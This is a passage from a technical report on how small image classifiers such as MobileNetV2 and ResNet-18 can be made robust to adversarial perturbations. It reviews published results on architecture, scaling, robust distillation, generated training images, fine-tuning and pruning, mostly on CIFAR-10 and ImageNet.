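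The ratio inside the brackets, of the size term to the data term, is β/α, or about 0.96, whatever the amount of computation. Computation is proportional to N × D, so one percent more parameters requires as much extra computation as one percent more images. At the best choice of N and D, both increases must therefore lower the loss by the same amount, which means that α · A/N*^α = β · B′/D*^β.

The table applies the equation with the published exponents. The second column uses the 79-million-parameter network as the starting point.

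| Share of the best size | Example, in parameters | Training images needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79 million | 1 × | 1 × |
| 50% | 40 million | 2.3 × | 1.14 × |
| 25% | 20 million | 7.9 × | 2.0 × |
| 10% | 7.9 million | 210 × | 21 × |
| 6% | 4.7 million | about 75,000 × | about 4,500 × |
| 5.1% | 4.0 million | infinite | infinite |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network from its best size requires only about 10% more computation, although their equation with the rounded exponents gives about 14%. Below a quarter of the best size, the extra computation required rises steeply.

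The last row follows from setting the bracket to zero. The size term then equals the whole of the loss that the original network and its data had left to remove, so the data term would have to vanish:

ω_N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α) = (1 + 0.24/0.23)^(−1/0.24) ≈ 0.051

By this formula, a WideResNet with fewer than about 4 million parameters cannot match the 79-million-parameter network, however much data it is trained on. MobileNetV2 has only 2.2 million. If the 366-million-parameter network was also the best choice for the amount of computation used, matching it takes at least about 19 million parameters, which rules out every network this report defines as small.

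These limits are extrapolations and probably too generous to small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded from the fit every run that trained a network of under 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images, because the small networks did worse than the formula predicted. This removed 12 of the 40 runs on the best image set. The 6-million-parameter network had a higher loss than predicted on the larger datasets. Including the omitted runs barely changes the exponents and moves the limit only from 5.1% to 5.3%, but the formula does not describe networks too small to fit their data. The fit also covers only WideResNets, and a better architecture with the same number of parameters could shift the limit.

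### The same parameters in a better arrangement

A WideResNet processes an image in three stages. Each new stage works on a smaller version of the image with more filters, so the last stage holds most of the parameters. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the number of layers in each stage of WideResNet-34-10, which has 46 million parameters, and trained 125 versions. All of them used PGD training on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

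More parameters did not reliably help. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million differed in robustness by up to 6 points. The standard arrangement of layers ranked 45th of the 125. The best networks had most of their layers in the first two stages and very few in the last. Narrowing the last stage from 10 units of width to 4 also helped, shrinking the network to 17 million parameters and raising its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.0% to 54.3%.

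The team then scaled this improved design up and down. The last column below is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.6% | 50.9% | 63% |
| 4.27 million | 84.3% | 54.1% | 64% |
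| 17.05 million | 87.0% | 55.0% | 63% |
| 38.33 million | 87.7% | 55.3% | 63% |
| 68.12 million | 88.1% | 55.4% | 63% |

The share of correct answers that survive the attack stays almost constant as the network grows 64-fold, so on this dataset the small network is less robust mainly because it makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Huang, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, the largest change in output that an attack causes relative to the change in input. This was much lower for the smallest network than for the larger ones, so the smallest network was smoother, though less accurate.

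They explain the harm from extra capacity with a theorem. If a fully connected network's weights are random with standard deviation σ, its expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product, over all layers, of (√h_before + √h_after) · σ, where h_before and h_after are the widths on either side of the layer. The bound grows with width and depth. This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which limits how smooth a network of a given size can be, because the theorem only limits how rough a random one can be. The theorem's argument about width is weak because developers normally start training with σ proportional to 1/√h, which cancels the width out of the product.

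The same 17-million-parameter design scored 54.3% in one of the paper's experiments and 55.0% in another. The difference between 38 and 68 million parameters is therefore within random variation, and the 1.3-point difference between 4 and 68 million is only weak evidence that size matters. The improved arrangement also gained less under the stronger AutoAttack. With plain adversarial training, it added 0.8 points to VGG-11, 0.2 to DenseNet-121 and 0.9 to a large WideResNet.

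In 2023, Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. According to their supplementary materials, they tested their scaling rules on networks of 5 to 270 million parameters. They again found that the last stage should be small, and that a deep, narrow network is more robust than a shallow, wide one that does the same amount of arithmetic. In their comparison of standard WideResNets trained with TRADES, going from 36.5 to 267 million parameters raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.7% to 52.8%. RobustResNet-A1, a redesigned network with 19.2 million parameters, reached 54.4%.

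On a device, parameters take up storage, while arithmetic uses time and battery power. RobustResNet-A1 has half the parameters of the 36.5-million-parameter WideResNet but needs almost the same number of operations per image, about 5 billion. The large design of Huang, Wang and colleagues needs twice the arithmetic of a WideResNet with a similar number of parameters, because it moves capacity into the early stages, where the images are larger. A developer who copies these designs saves storage but may not save energy.

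### Networks designed for phones

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, trained more than 150 networks on the larger ImageNet photographs. They kept most of the networks at about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50, to measure each design choice separately. Combining the choices that helped raised accuracy on unaltered images from 56.1% to 62.3% and accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 30.4% to 39.9%, without adding parameters.

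MobileNetV2, the standard phone network, consists of inverted bottlenecks, blocks that expand the number of channels, filter them, and then compress them again. Peng and colleagues found that these blocks lower robustness. MobileNetV2 also filters each channel separately, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. In their experiments, splitting the channels into two groups improved robustness, but splitting them further gradually removed the gain. When they compared complete networks trained with a fast one-step method, MobileNetV2 and another lightweight network, SqueezeNet-1.1, were among the least robust. Huang, Lu and colleagues also found no network size at which inverted bottlenecks beat the alternatives on CIFAR-10.

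Both groups tested the blocks in networks several times larger than MobileNetV2, and they mostly compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. Phone developers also have to limit arithmetic, and separate filtering might look better if the compared networks used equal amounts of it. The evidence therefore shows that a standard phone network is a poor starting point for adversarial training, but not which design with 2 or 3 million parameters would be best.

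The advice also conflicts on squeeze-and-excitation, a small module in MobileNetV3 that scales whole channels up or down. Peng and colleagues found that it improved robustness on ImageNet by about 2 points. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard module lowered robustness by about half a point and helped only after they added a connection that lets the signal bypass it.

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 standard ImageNet architectures, including several widths of MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, as well as more than 1,200 networks found by automated search. Robustness rose with size in almost every family, but for some lightweight architectures neither a larger version nor extra data improved it. The study tested adversarial training separately from architecture, as one of more than ten training techniques, so this result is better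 evidence about ordinarily trained networks than about adversarially trained ones.

### The robustness gap in figures

The next table lists CIFAR-10 results for a perturbation budget of 8/255. The rows differ in training method and data as well as network size, so comparing two rows shows the effect of size only if both networks come from the same family and the same source.

| Network and training | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Source |
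|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34 with narrow last stage, PGD training | 1.07 million | 80.6% | 50.9% | – | Huang, Wang and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121, PGD training | 7.0 million | 86.1% | 54.8% | 50.3% | Huang, Wang and colleagues |
| VGG-11, PGD training | 9.2 million | 77.8% | 45.5% | 39.8% | Huang, Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 11.2 million | 81.7% | 50.7% | – | Zhang and colleagues |
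| RobustResNet-A1, TRADES | 19.2 million | 85.5% | 58.7% | 54.4% | Huang, Lu and colleagues |
| WideResNet-34-12, PGD training | 66.5 million | 87.2% | 53.1% | 49.2% | Huang, Wang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-82-8, TRADES and generated images | 79 million | 93.1% | – | 71.6% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | 267 million | 85.5% | 56.8% | 52.8% | Huang, Lu and colleagues |
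| WideResNet-94-16, TRADES and generated images | 366 million | 93.7% | – | 73.7% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16, the most robust RobustBench model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison | 366 million | 93.6% | – | 75.3% | Bunzel |

Without extra data, architecture matters more than size. Under AutoAttack, DenseNet-121 is more accurate than a WideResNet with nearly ten times as many parameters, and it beats the slightly larger VGG-11 by more than 10 points. In the one family that Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled, the network with 1 million parameters is 4.5 points less robust than the one with 68 million, and its clean accuracy is 7.5 points lower.

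These experiments probably understate the gap between small and large networks, because 50,000 images are too few for a large network. WideResNet-34-12 reached 49.2% under AutoAttack at its best point in training but only 46.1% at the end, a sign that it had begun to memorise its training images. With 500,000 additional images and a training method designed for them, it reached 61.0% and did not decline late in training. Between 4 and 68 million parameters, Huang, Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 1.3 points, while the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to millions of images gives about 6. A small network falls further behind as the data improves, unless the extra data or a larger teacher helps it more than it helps the large network.

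On ImageNet, the gap between small and large networks is wide even with ordinary training data. All the figures below come from Peng and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 22 million | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 63.9% | 35.0% |
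| RobArch-S | 26 million | 70.2% | 44.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| RobArch-L | 104 million | 73.4% | 48.9% |

The same earlier study trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, which belong to one family. ResNet-18, the smallest, has 12.8 points lower robust accuracy and 15.9 points lower clean accuracy than WideResNet-50-2, the largest. Its robust accuracy is also 23.6 points below RobArch-L's, but part of that difference comes from RobArch-L's better design. This AutoAttack comparison does not include MobileNetV2, but its poor result under the fast training method gives little reason to expect it to beat ResNet-18.

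The share of correct answers that survive attack was constant across network sizes on CIFAR-10, but it rises with size on these larger photographs. Under attack, ResNet-18 keeps 48% of the answers it gets right on unaltered images, WideResNet-50-2 keeps 56% and RobArch-L keeps 67%. With 1,000 classes to separate, the small network also makes more mistakes before any attack.

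## Experiments that train small networks with larger teachers or extra data

A developer who has to keep a network small can still train it with a larger robust network as the teacher, add millions of generated images to the training data, or start from weights pretrained on a large dataset.

### How robust distillation works

Ordinary distillation trains a student to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) found that this can pass on some of the teacher's robustness even when the student trains only on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had 44.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and its MobileNetV2 student reached 38.2%. The student of a normally trained teacher scored 0%. Robustness did not always transfer well, however. A more robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10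 with 56.6% accuracy under attack, produced a student with only 21.7%, and on CIFAR-100 the student kept about 1%.

Their remedy, ARD, attacks the student while it learns. For each batch, the code does three things:

1. It runs the teacher on the unaltered images and keeps the resulting probabilities.
2. It runs PGD against the student's current weights, looking for permitted changes that raise the student's loss on the correct label.
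3. It runs the student on the altered images and updates the student's weights, so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered images.

The student thus learns to answer under attack as the teacher answers without one. The loss is

α · t² · KL( S_t(x + δ), T_t(x) ) + (1 − α) · L( S_t(x), y )

where S and T are the outputs of student and teacher, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and L is the ordinary loss on the label y. The temperature t divides the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If one class is 20 times as probable as another, a temperature of 30 reduces that ratio to about 1.1, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. Dividing the scores shrinks the gradient, and the factor t² compensates. Goldblum and colleagues normally set α to 1, which removes the label from the loss but not from the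 attack. They also tried showing the teacher the altered image, and accuracy fell both with and without an attack.

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the label entirely. Their method, RSLAD, uses the loss

(1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + α · KL( S(x + δ), T(x) )

and chooses δ to push the student's output as far as possible from T(x), the teacher's output on the unaltered image. RSLAD therefore changes both the attack and the lesson, and it drops the temperature.

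The team tested each change on a ResNet-18 student and trained every version for 300 passes through the data. ARD scored 49.7% under AutoAttack. Replacing its attack raised this to 50.4%, replacing its loss raised it to 49.9%, and replacing both raised it to 51.5% but lowered clean accuracy by one point. Gains of under a point could be chance, so only the combined gain of 1.8 points is reasonably clear. Goldblum and colleagues had also tried attacks that maximize the divergence instead of the loss on the label, and reported lower clean accuracy and no gain in robustness.

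The teacher's robustness matters more than these details. When Zi and colleagues replaced the robust teacher's probabilities with those of a normally trained network, the student's AutoAttack score fell from 51.5% to 42.9%. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes instead gave 47.9%. A developer can also blend the teacher's probabilities with the true labels. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that the true labels raise clean accuracy and the teacher's probabilities raise robustness, with the best compromise near an equal mix.

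### Results for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2

The table gives the results of Zi and colleagues at a budget of 8/255, with clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best against a PGD attack. The teacher is a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-100.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
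|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.4 / 45.8 | 82.5 / 46.3 | 57.5 / 21.8 | 56.9 / 24.7 |
| TRADES | 81.9 / 49.2 | 80.6 / 47.2 | 55.2 / 23.9 | 56.2 / 24.2 |
| ARD | 83.9 / 49.2 | 83.2 / 48.3 | 60.6 / 25.7 | 59.8 / 25.5 |
| RSLAD | 83.4 / 51.5 | 83.4 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 26.7 | 59.0 / 26.1 |
| The teacher itself | 84.9 / 53.1 | 84.9 / 53.1 | 60.9 / 30.0 | 60.9 / 30.0 |

On CIFAR-10, ARD does not make ResNet-18 more robust than TRADES does, but clean accuracy is two points higher. RSLAD improves on TRADES by two to three points under AutoAttack in every column and also has higher clean accuracy. MobileNetV2 has a fifth of ResNet-18's parameters and scores within about a point of it.

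Goldblum and colleagues reported larger gains. A ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD rose from 44.5% to 51.2% when it learned from an adversarially trained copy of itself. However, their starting network was weak. Zi and colleagues reached 49.1% with the same architecture and ordinary PGD training, so most of the improvement was available without a teacher.

### Why a more robust teacher can produce a weaker student

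Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with six teachers, ranging from another ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16. The student improved as the teachers grew, did best with the WideResNet-34-10, and then got worse. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the larger teachers were too complex for the student to imitate.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 students with teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard. A teacher with 56.9% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 52.2%. The WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.7%, produced a student with 44.1%, which is less than TRADES achieves without a teacher. Teacher size alone does not explain this, since teachers of the same architecture produced students with very different robustness.

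The poor teachers were more certain than the good ones. They gave almost all the probability to the correct class even on images altered to fool the student, so their outputs carried little more information than a label. Their students' accuracy against PGD peaked during training and then fell five to seven points, while their performance on the training images kept improving. Lee and Chung also mixed true labels into a good teacher's outputs. The more weight they gave the labels, the more the student's predictions varied from one training set to another, and the more it overfitted.

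They trace the problem to attacks on the student that do not transfer to the teacher. For each training image, they gave the teacher the version of the image produced by attacking the student. They counted the image as transferable if the teacher's output was closer to its output under an attack designed for the teacher than to its output on the clean image. With the teacher that scored 56.9%, 98% of the training images were transferable, against 20% with the teacher that scored 73.7%.

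Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, then looked for the images that cause the damage. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and counted the training images that all 60 still got wrong at peak robustness.

| Network | Images that all 60 versions misclassified | Share of the training set |
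|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable for the given network, and they interpret the trend as evidence that small networks lack the capacity to represent the features involved. That is plausible, but a large network can also fit a mislabelled or ambiguous training image by memorising it, so a lower count of unlearnable images does not prove that the large network learned something useful.

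Their theory shows how such images can spoil distillation. In a two-class model, let f be the student's score for the correct class and p the probability that the teacher gives to that class. The student minimises

p · log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^f)

which is lowest when the student's own probability for the class equals p. If the teacher is undecided, p is 0.5 and the best score is zero, which a student that sees nothing useful in the image gives anyway. If the teacher is certain, p is close to 1 and the student has to produce a high score from an image in which it can find no usable signal. It can do so only by memorising the image's random noise, and an attacker can then exploit the weights that store the noise. Lee and Chung prove that, in this model, the student's error under attack on new images tends to zero with the undecided teacher and stays near one half or above with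 the certain one.

The model's main premise is an assumption that the student's weights cannot respond at all to the hard feature. The training attack also changes only the part of the image that carries the signal, while the test attack can change the noise as well, so the student never trains against the attack that defeats it. The experiments on real images are therefore better evidence. Lee and Chung took CIFAR-10 images that ResNet-18 can learn and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, students of a confident teacher and networks with plain PGD training got steadily worse, while students of an uncertain teacher did not.

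Developers can use this to choose a teacher before running distillation. They train one reference network with PGD, collect the training images it gets wrong at its best point, and measure the entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions on those images under attack. Entropy is zero for complete certainty and 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. With a teacher whose entropy was 0.06, five distillation methods produced ResNet-18 students that averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a teacher whose entropy was 1.88, the same five methods averaged 50.6%. The choice of teacher made a difference of about ten points, while the choice of method made a difference of about four with the better teacher.

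When the teacher stops training also matters. A ResNet-18 student did well when its teacher was saved at peak robustness, but overfitted badly when the teacher was saved at the end of training. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* also reports an optimal stopping point for teachers.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Lee and Chung's 2025 method, SAAD, keeps the overconfident teacher but reduces its influence on images where the teacher is certain. It multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the altered image. SAAD takes this loss from IGDM, another 2025 method, which also passes on indirect information about the teacher's gradients. Removing the images that do not transfer, instead of giving them less weight, did not improve results.

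The next table shows clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, from Lee and Chung's experiments. The "very robust" CIFAR-10 teacher is the 73.7% network, and the CIFAR-100 teacher scores 42.7% under AutoAttack. The "undecided" teacher is a WideResNet-34-20 from the same family as the 56.9% network.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, very robust teacher | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, undecided teacher | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, very robust teacher | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
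|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.7 / 46.5 | 82.7 / 46.5 | 81.8 / 46.5 | 53.4 / 22.3 |
| RSLAD | 84.3 / 44.4 | 84.1 / 50.6 | 83.2 / 42.6 | 56.7 / 22.7 |
| IGDM | 84.8 / 44.9 | 85.3 / 52.6 | 84.1 / 43.6 | 56.4 / 24.8 |
| SAAD | 84.3 / 50.3 | 85.8 / 52.7 | 82.0 / 49.9 | 59.1 / 27.6 |

SAAD makes a poor teacher usable, but it does not make the 73.7% teacher a better teacher than the much less robust undecided one. With the undecided teacher, SAAD does as well as IGDM. Part of the gain over TRADES also depends on the baseline, since Lee and Chung's TRADES network scores 46.5%, while Zi and colleagues' scored 49.2%.

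All these figures are for the attack that the student trained against. Lee and Chung also tested a SAAD student on six kinds of attack absent from its training, including larger budgets and changes that no per-pixel limit describes. The student scored 50.4% under AutoAttack but averaged 27.2% on these attacks, compared with 18% to 25% for the other methods.

### Training on generated images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and can then turn pure noise into a new image. Gowal and colleagues used such images for adversarial training in 2021, and Wang and colleagues improved the results in 2023 with a better generator. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe, in which each batch contains about four generated images for every original and the network trains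 on the batch with ten-step TRADES.

Adding generated images to the training data helps large networks a lot. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2, a transformer with about a third of the parameters of WideResNet-70-16, on different mixtures of original and generated images. With only the 50,000 original images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every original, drawn from a pool of 50 million, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%.

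Wang and colleagues' WideResNets, trained with generated images, have higher AutoAttack scores than ordinary TRADES networks of the same size. With 36.5 million parameters, the score rises from 51.7% to 67.3%, and with 267 million, from 52.8% to 70.7%. The larger network appears to benefit more, gaining about 18 points rather than 16, but the scores without generated images come from a different research group, so some of the difference may come from other training settings.

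The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues is the best guide for smaller networks. Their formula implies that increasing the number of good generated images from 5 million to 100 million adds about 8 points of accuracy under PGD at any network size, but it overestimated the accuracy of small networks on the larger datasets. A network the size of ResNet-18 should therefore gain from generated images, but less than a large network would, and a MobileNetV2 should gain even less.

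Lee and Chung trained their students on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but distillation may also work well with generated images. Two of their worst teachers, from Gowal and Bartoldson, were trained on generated images, and a student trained on the same images might match those teachers more easily.

### Fine-tuning a small pretrained network

Many on-device classifiers have only a few thousand labelled training images, too few for adversarial training from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares ways to adapt pretrained networks to six such tasks, including recognising aircraft, flowers, pet breeds and land use in satellite images. The study covers 40 pretrained networks and two losses, PGD-style adversarial training and TRADES, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 during training. Unlike earlier work on robust fine-tuning, it includes networks of 5 to 10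 million parameters.

The test covers unaltered images, AutoAttack under three measures of the size of a change, and common faults such as blur, noise and compression. The score is the sum of the accuracies over these five conditions and six datasets, with a maximum of 30, and the last column gives the average.

| Size | Best network after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning | Score out of 30 | Average accuracy |
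|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 million | CoaT (tiny) | 15.83 | 53% |
| 25–30 million | ConvNeXt (tiny) | 16.49 | 55% |
| 80–90 million | ConvNeXt (base) | 19.79 | 66% |

The best small network, a hybrid of convolutions and attention, came within two points of the best medium one and ranked 18th among the 80 combinations of network and loss. The averages include results on unaltered images and images with ordinary blur, so they do not measure only resistance to a white-box attacker. The tuning budget was a fixed amount of computation, which may have favoured small networks because each trial takes less computation.

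Small networks also performed less consistently across kinds of alteration. The average rank correlation between performance on one kind and performance on another was 0.61 for small networks and 0.85 for large ones, so a small network's AutoAttack score is a weaker guide to how well it will handle a blurred camera image.

Developers can reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning by training for only five epochs or updating only the last layer. The best scores then fall to about 41% and 43% on average, respectively, and the highest-scoring networks are those that were pretrained adversarially. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found no such pretrained weights for networks of 5 to 10 million parameters. ResNet-18 is slightly larger, but its adversarially trained ImageNet version was the least robust network in the AutoAttack comparison of Peng and colleagues. Developers of phone-sized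 classifiers therefore need full fine-tuning, which runs a ten-step attack before every update.

### How much of the gap closes, and at what cost

How much of the gap to a large network a small one closes depends on which large network we compare with. RSLAD closes a little over half of the gap between a TRADES-trained student and the teachers Zi and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and between a third and a half on CIFAR-100. The best ResNet-18 student in Lee and Chung's experiments closes 6 of the 27 points to the 73.7% network, or 3.5 of 24.5 if we start from the better TRADES baseline. On CIFAR-100, SAAD closes about 5 of 20 points. The gain is much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where a network of ResNet-18's size rises from 13.3% to 23.4% with a teacher at 31.3%.

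An attacker who holds the weights of the best CIFAR-10 student can still get a wrong answer on 47% of the test images, including the 14% that the student misclassifies without an attack. Changing the architecture can improve robustness as much as adding a teacher. DenseNet-121, trained with plain PGD and no teacher, matches the AutoAttack score of the MobileNetV2 student that Zi and colleagues trained with RSLAD, though it needs far more arithmetic.

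Distillation adds little computation. Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 in 41 hours on one graphics card, with or without ARD. A faster version that reuses each gradient took 5 hours, but the student's accuracy under PGD fell from 50.4% to 37.1%. ARD and RSLAD give the teacher only unaltered images, so a developer with a fixed set of images can compute the teacher's outputs once and store them. SAAD needs the teacher's output for every freshly altered image, so the teacher has to run throughout training.

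Training the teacher takes more of the extra computation. A WideResNet-34-10 needs about 70 times as much arithmetic per image as MobileNetV2, so training it adversarially for the same number of steps takes about 70 times as much computation. Public robust teachers exist for CIFAR and ImageNet, but a company that wants to recognise its own machine parts or wake words will probably have to train one. An ordinary teacher is no substitute for a robust one. MobileNetV2 students trained with ARD and an ordinary teacher reached at most 44.6% accuracy under PGD, less than the 46.9% that the same network reached with adversarial training and no teacher.

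The teacher doesn't have to be very large, though. In experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, MobileNetV2 reached 50.2% with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as its teacher and 50.4% with the WideResNet. ResNet-18 needs about six times as much arithmetic as the student.

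## Experiments on pruned, quantised and microcontroller networks

Developers compress most on-device classifiers between training and release by deleting some of the connections (pruning), storing the weights with fewer bits (quantisation), or both. Each step changes the function that the network computes, so it can undo some of the robustness that adversarial training produced.

### Why deleting connections could help or harm

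Pruning sets some of a network's weights θ to zero. The developer looks for a mask m, with a 0 or a 1 for each weight, that keeps at most k weights and minimises the loss of the network with weights θ ⊙ m, the elementwise product of the weights and the mask. In adversarial pruning, this is the loss on attacked inputs. There are too many masks to try them all, so practical methods approximate the best one. The method that needs the least computation deletes the weights closest to zero. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning deletes whole filters and leaves a smaller, ordinary network.

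Pruning can make a network less robust, because fewer weights leave less capacity for the curved decision boundary that robustness requires. Adversarial training also leaves fewer weights near zero than ordinary training does, so fewer can be removed without much loss of accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports this for VGG-16. On the other hand, pruning can reduce the severe overfitting of adversarially trained networks, because a network with fewer weights can memorise less. It also lets the developer start from a wide network, which is easier to train.

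The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between robustness, accuracy and compression. Naive compression tends to reduce robustness, while methods that take the attack into account can preserve much of it. Pruning without adversarial training is a poor defence. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, point out that one study that supports it tested only with the one-step FGSM attack.

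### Pruning a wide network or training a narrow one

A developer who wants a small network could train a narrow one directly instead of training a wide one and pruning it. Earlier research on ordinary training had found that this works at least as well as structured pruning. Ye and colleagues tested whether the same is true of adversarial training.

Their method, based on an optimisation technique called ADMM, prunes during training. It keeps a second copy of the weights, z, which always respects the pruning limit, and a running correction, u. Each round has three steps:

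1. The code attacks the current weights θ with PGD and updates them on the altered inputs. An added penalty, (ρ/2)·‖θ − z + u‖², pulls θ towards z.
2. It rebuilds z from θ + u by keeping the filters with the largest weights and setting the others to zero.
3. It adds the remaining difference, θ − z, to u, which strengthens the pull on weights that have not yet moved.

By the end, θ is close enough to z that deleting the unwanted filters does little damage.

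The smallest MNIST network that Ye and colleagues tested has the same layers as the 13,000-parameter network that collapsed in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and it collapsed too. Its accuracy was 11.35%, the share of test digits that are ones, both with and without an attack. Ye and colleagues then pruned a network with four times as many filters down to this size, and it reached 96.2% on unaltered digits and 89.4% under a 40-step PGD attack. Starting from eight times as many filters gave 97.3% and 92.2%. The tiny network therefore has enough capacity for this task, and the collapse is a failure of training from random weights. Of 21 combinations of starting weights and optimiser, only two avoided it. A microcontroller classifier that collapses under PGD training may be worth retrying by training a wider network and pruning it to size.

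The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 and narrower versions of it, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under PGD second. The parameter counts follow from the widths.

| Filters per layer, relative to ResNet-18 | Parameters | Trained from scratch | Pruned from full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | about 0.04 million | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 1/8 | about 0.18 million | 71.2 / 42.5 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
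| 1/4 | about 0.7 million | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 1/2 | about 2.8 million | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 |
| Full | 11.2 million | 82.7 / 49.3 | – |

Pruning helps most at the smallest size, where it adds 7 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points under attack. At the other sizes it adds between 0.4 and 2.2 points under attack, which could be partly chance. Width matters more than pruning. Accuracy under attack falls by 15 points from the full network to the narrowest, and pruning recovers about a quarter of that loss. At every width, the network still classifies correctly under attack close to 60% of the inputs it gets right without one. Huang, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in networks above a million parameters.

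The timing of pruning also matters. When the team trained the full-width network first and then deleted filters without retraining, accuracy almost always fell to 10%, the level of guessing. With retraining, the narrowest network reached 60.3% and 36.2%, slightly below the result of pruning during training.

All these CIFAR-10 figures are probably a few points too high because the attack took only ten steps. Ye and colleagues also used loss on the test images to choose which version of each network to report.

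### Letting the attack choose the connections

Small weights can be important. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives each connection of an adversarially trained network a score, initially proportional to its weight. Each forward pass uses only the connections with the highest scores. The backward pass then updates every score to lower the loss on attacked images, while the weights stay fixed. After 20 passes through the data, the method deletes the connections with the lowest scores and retrains the rest. The whole procedure takes about 1.1 times as much computation as one that deletes the smallest weights instead.

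On CIFAR-10, an unpruned VGG-16 had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% accuracy under PGD. With 90% of its connections removed, it had 80.5% and 49.5%, and with 99% removed, 73.2% and 41.7%. At 99%, deleting the smallest weights instead gave 63.2% and 34.1%, and training a compact network from scratch gave 34.4% and 24.6%.

Networks with little spare capacity lost more accuracy. Pruning 99% of MobileNetV2's weights left only about 22,000 and reduced its accuracy to 39.7% clean and 26.4% robust. With the ADMM method, both fell to 10%. Losses were also larger on ImageNet, where removing 95% of a ResNet-50's connections reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1% on unaltered photographs and from 32.0% to 21.4% under attack at 4/255.

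In a separate experiment, Sehwag and colleagues took a normally trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy and deleted half its connections without changing the remaining weights. The pruned network had 43.5% accuracy under PGD. Choosing which connections to keep can therefore make a network much more robust, even without changing its weights. This fits the refinement of the law of robustness that counts the information in that choice.

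Their attack used 50 steps and ten random restarts, which made it much stronger than that of Ye and colleagues. They repeated the tests with up to 1,000 steps and with the AutoAttack ensemble, and report that pruned and unpruned networks followed the same trend.

### Pruned networks under AutoAttack

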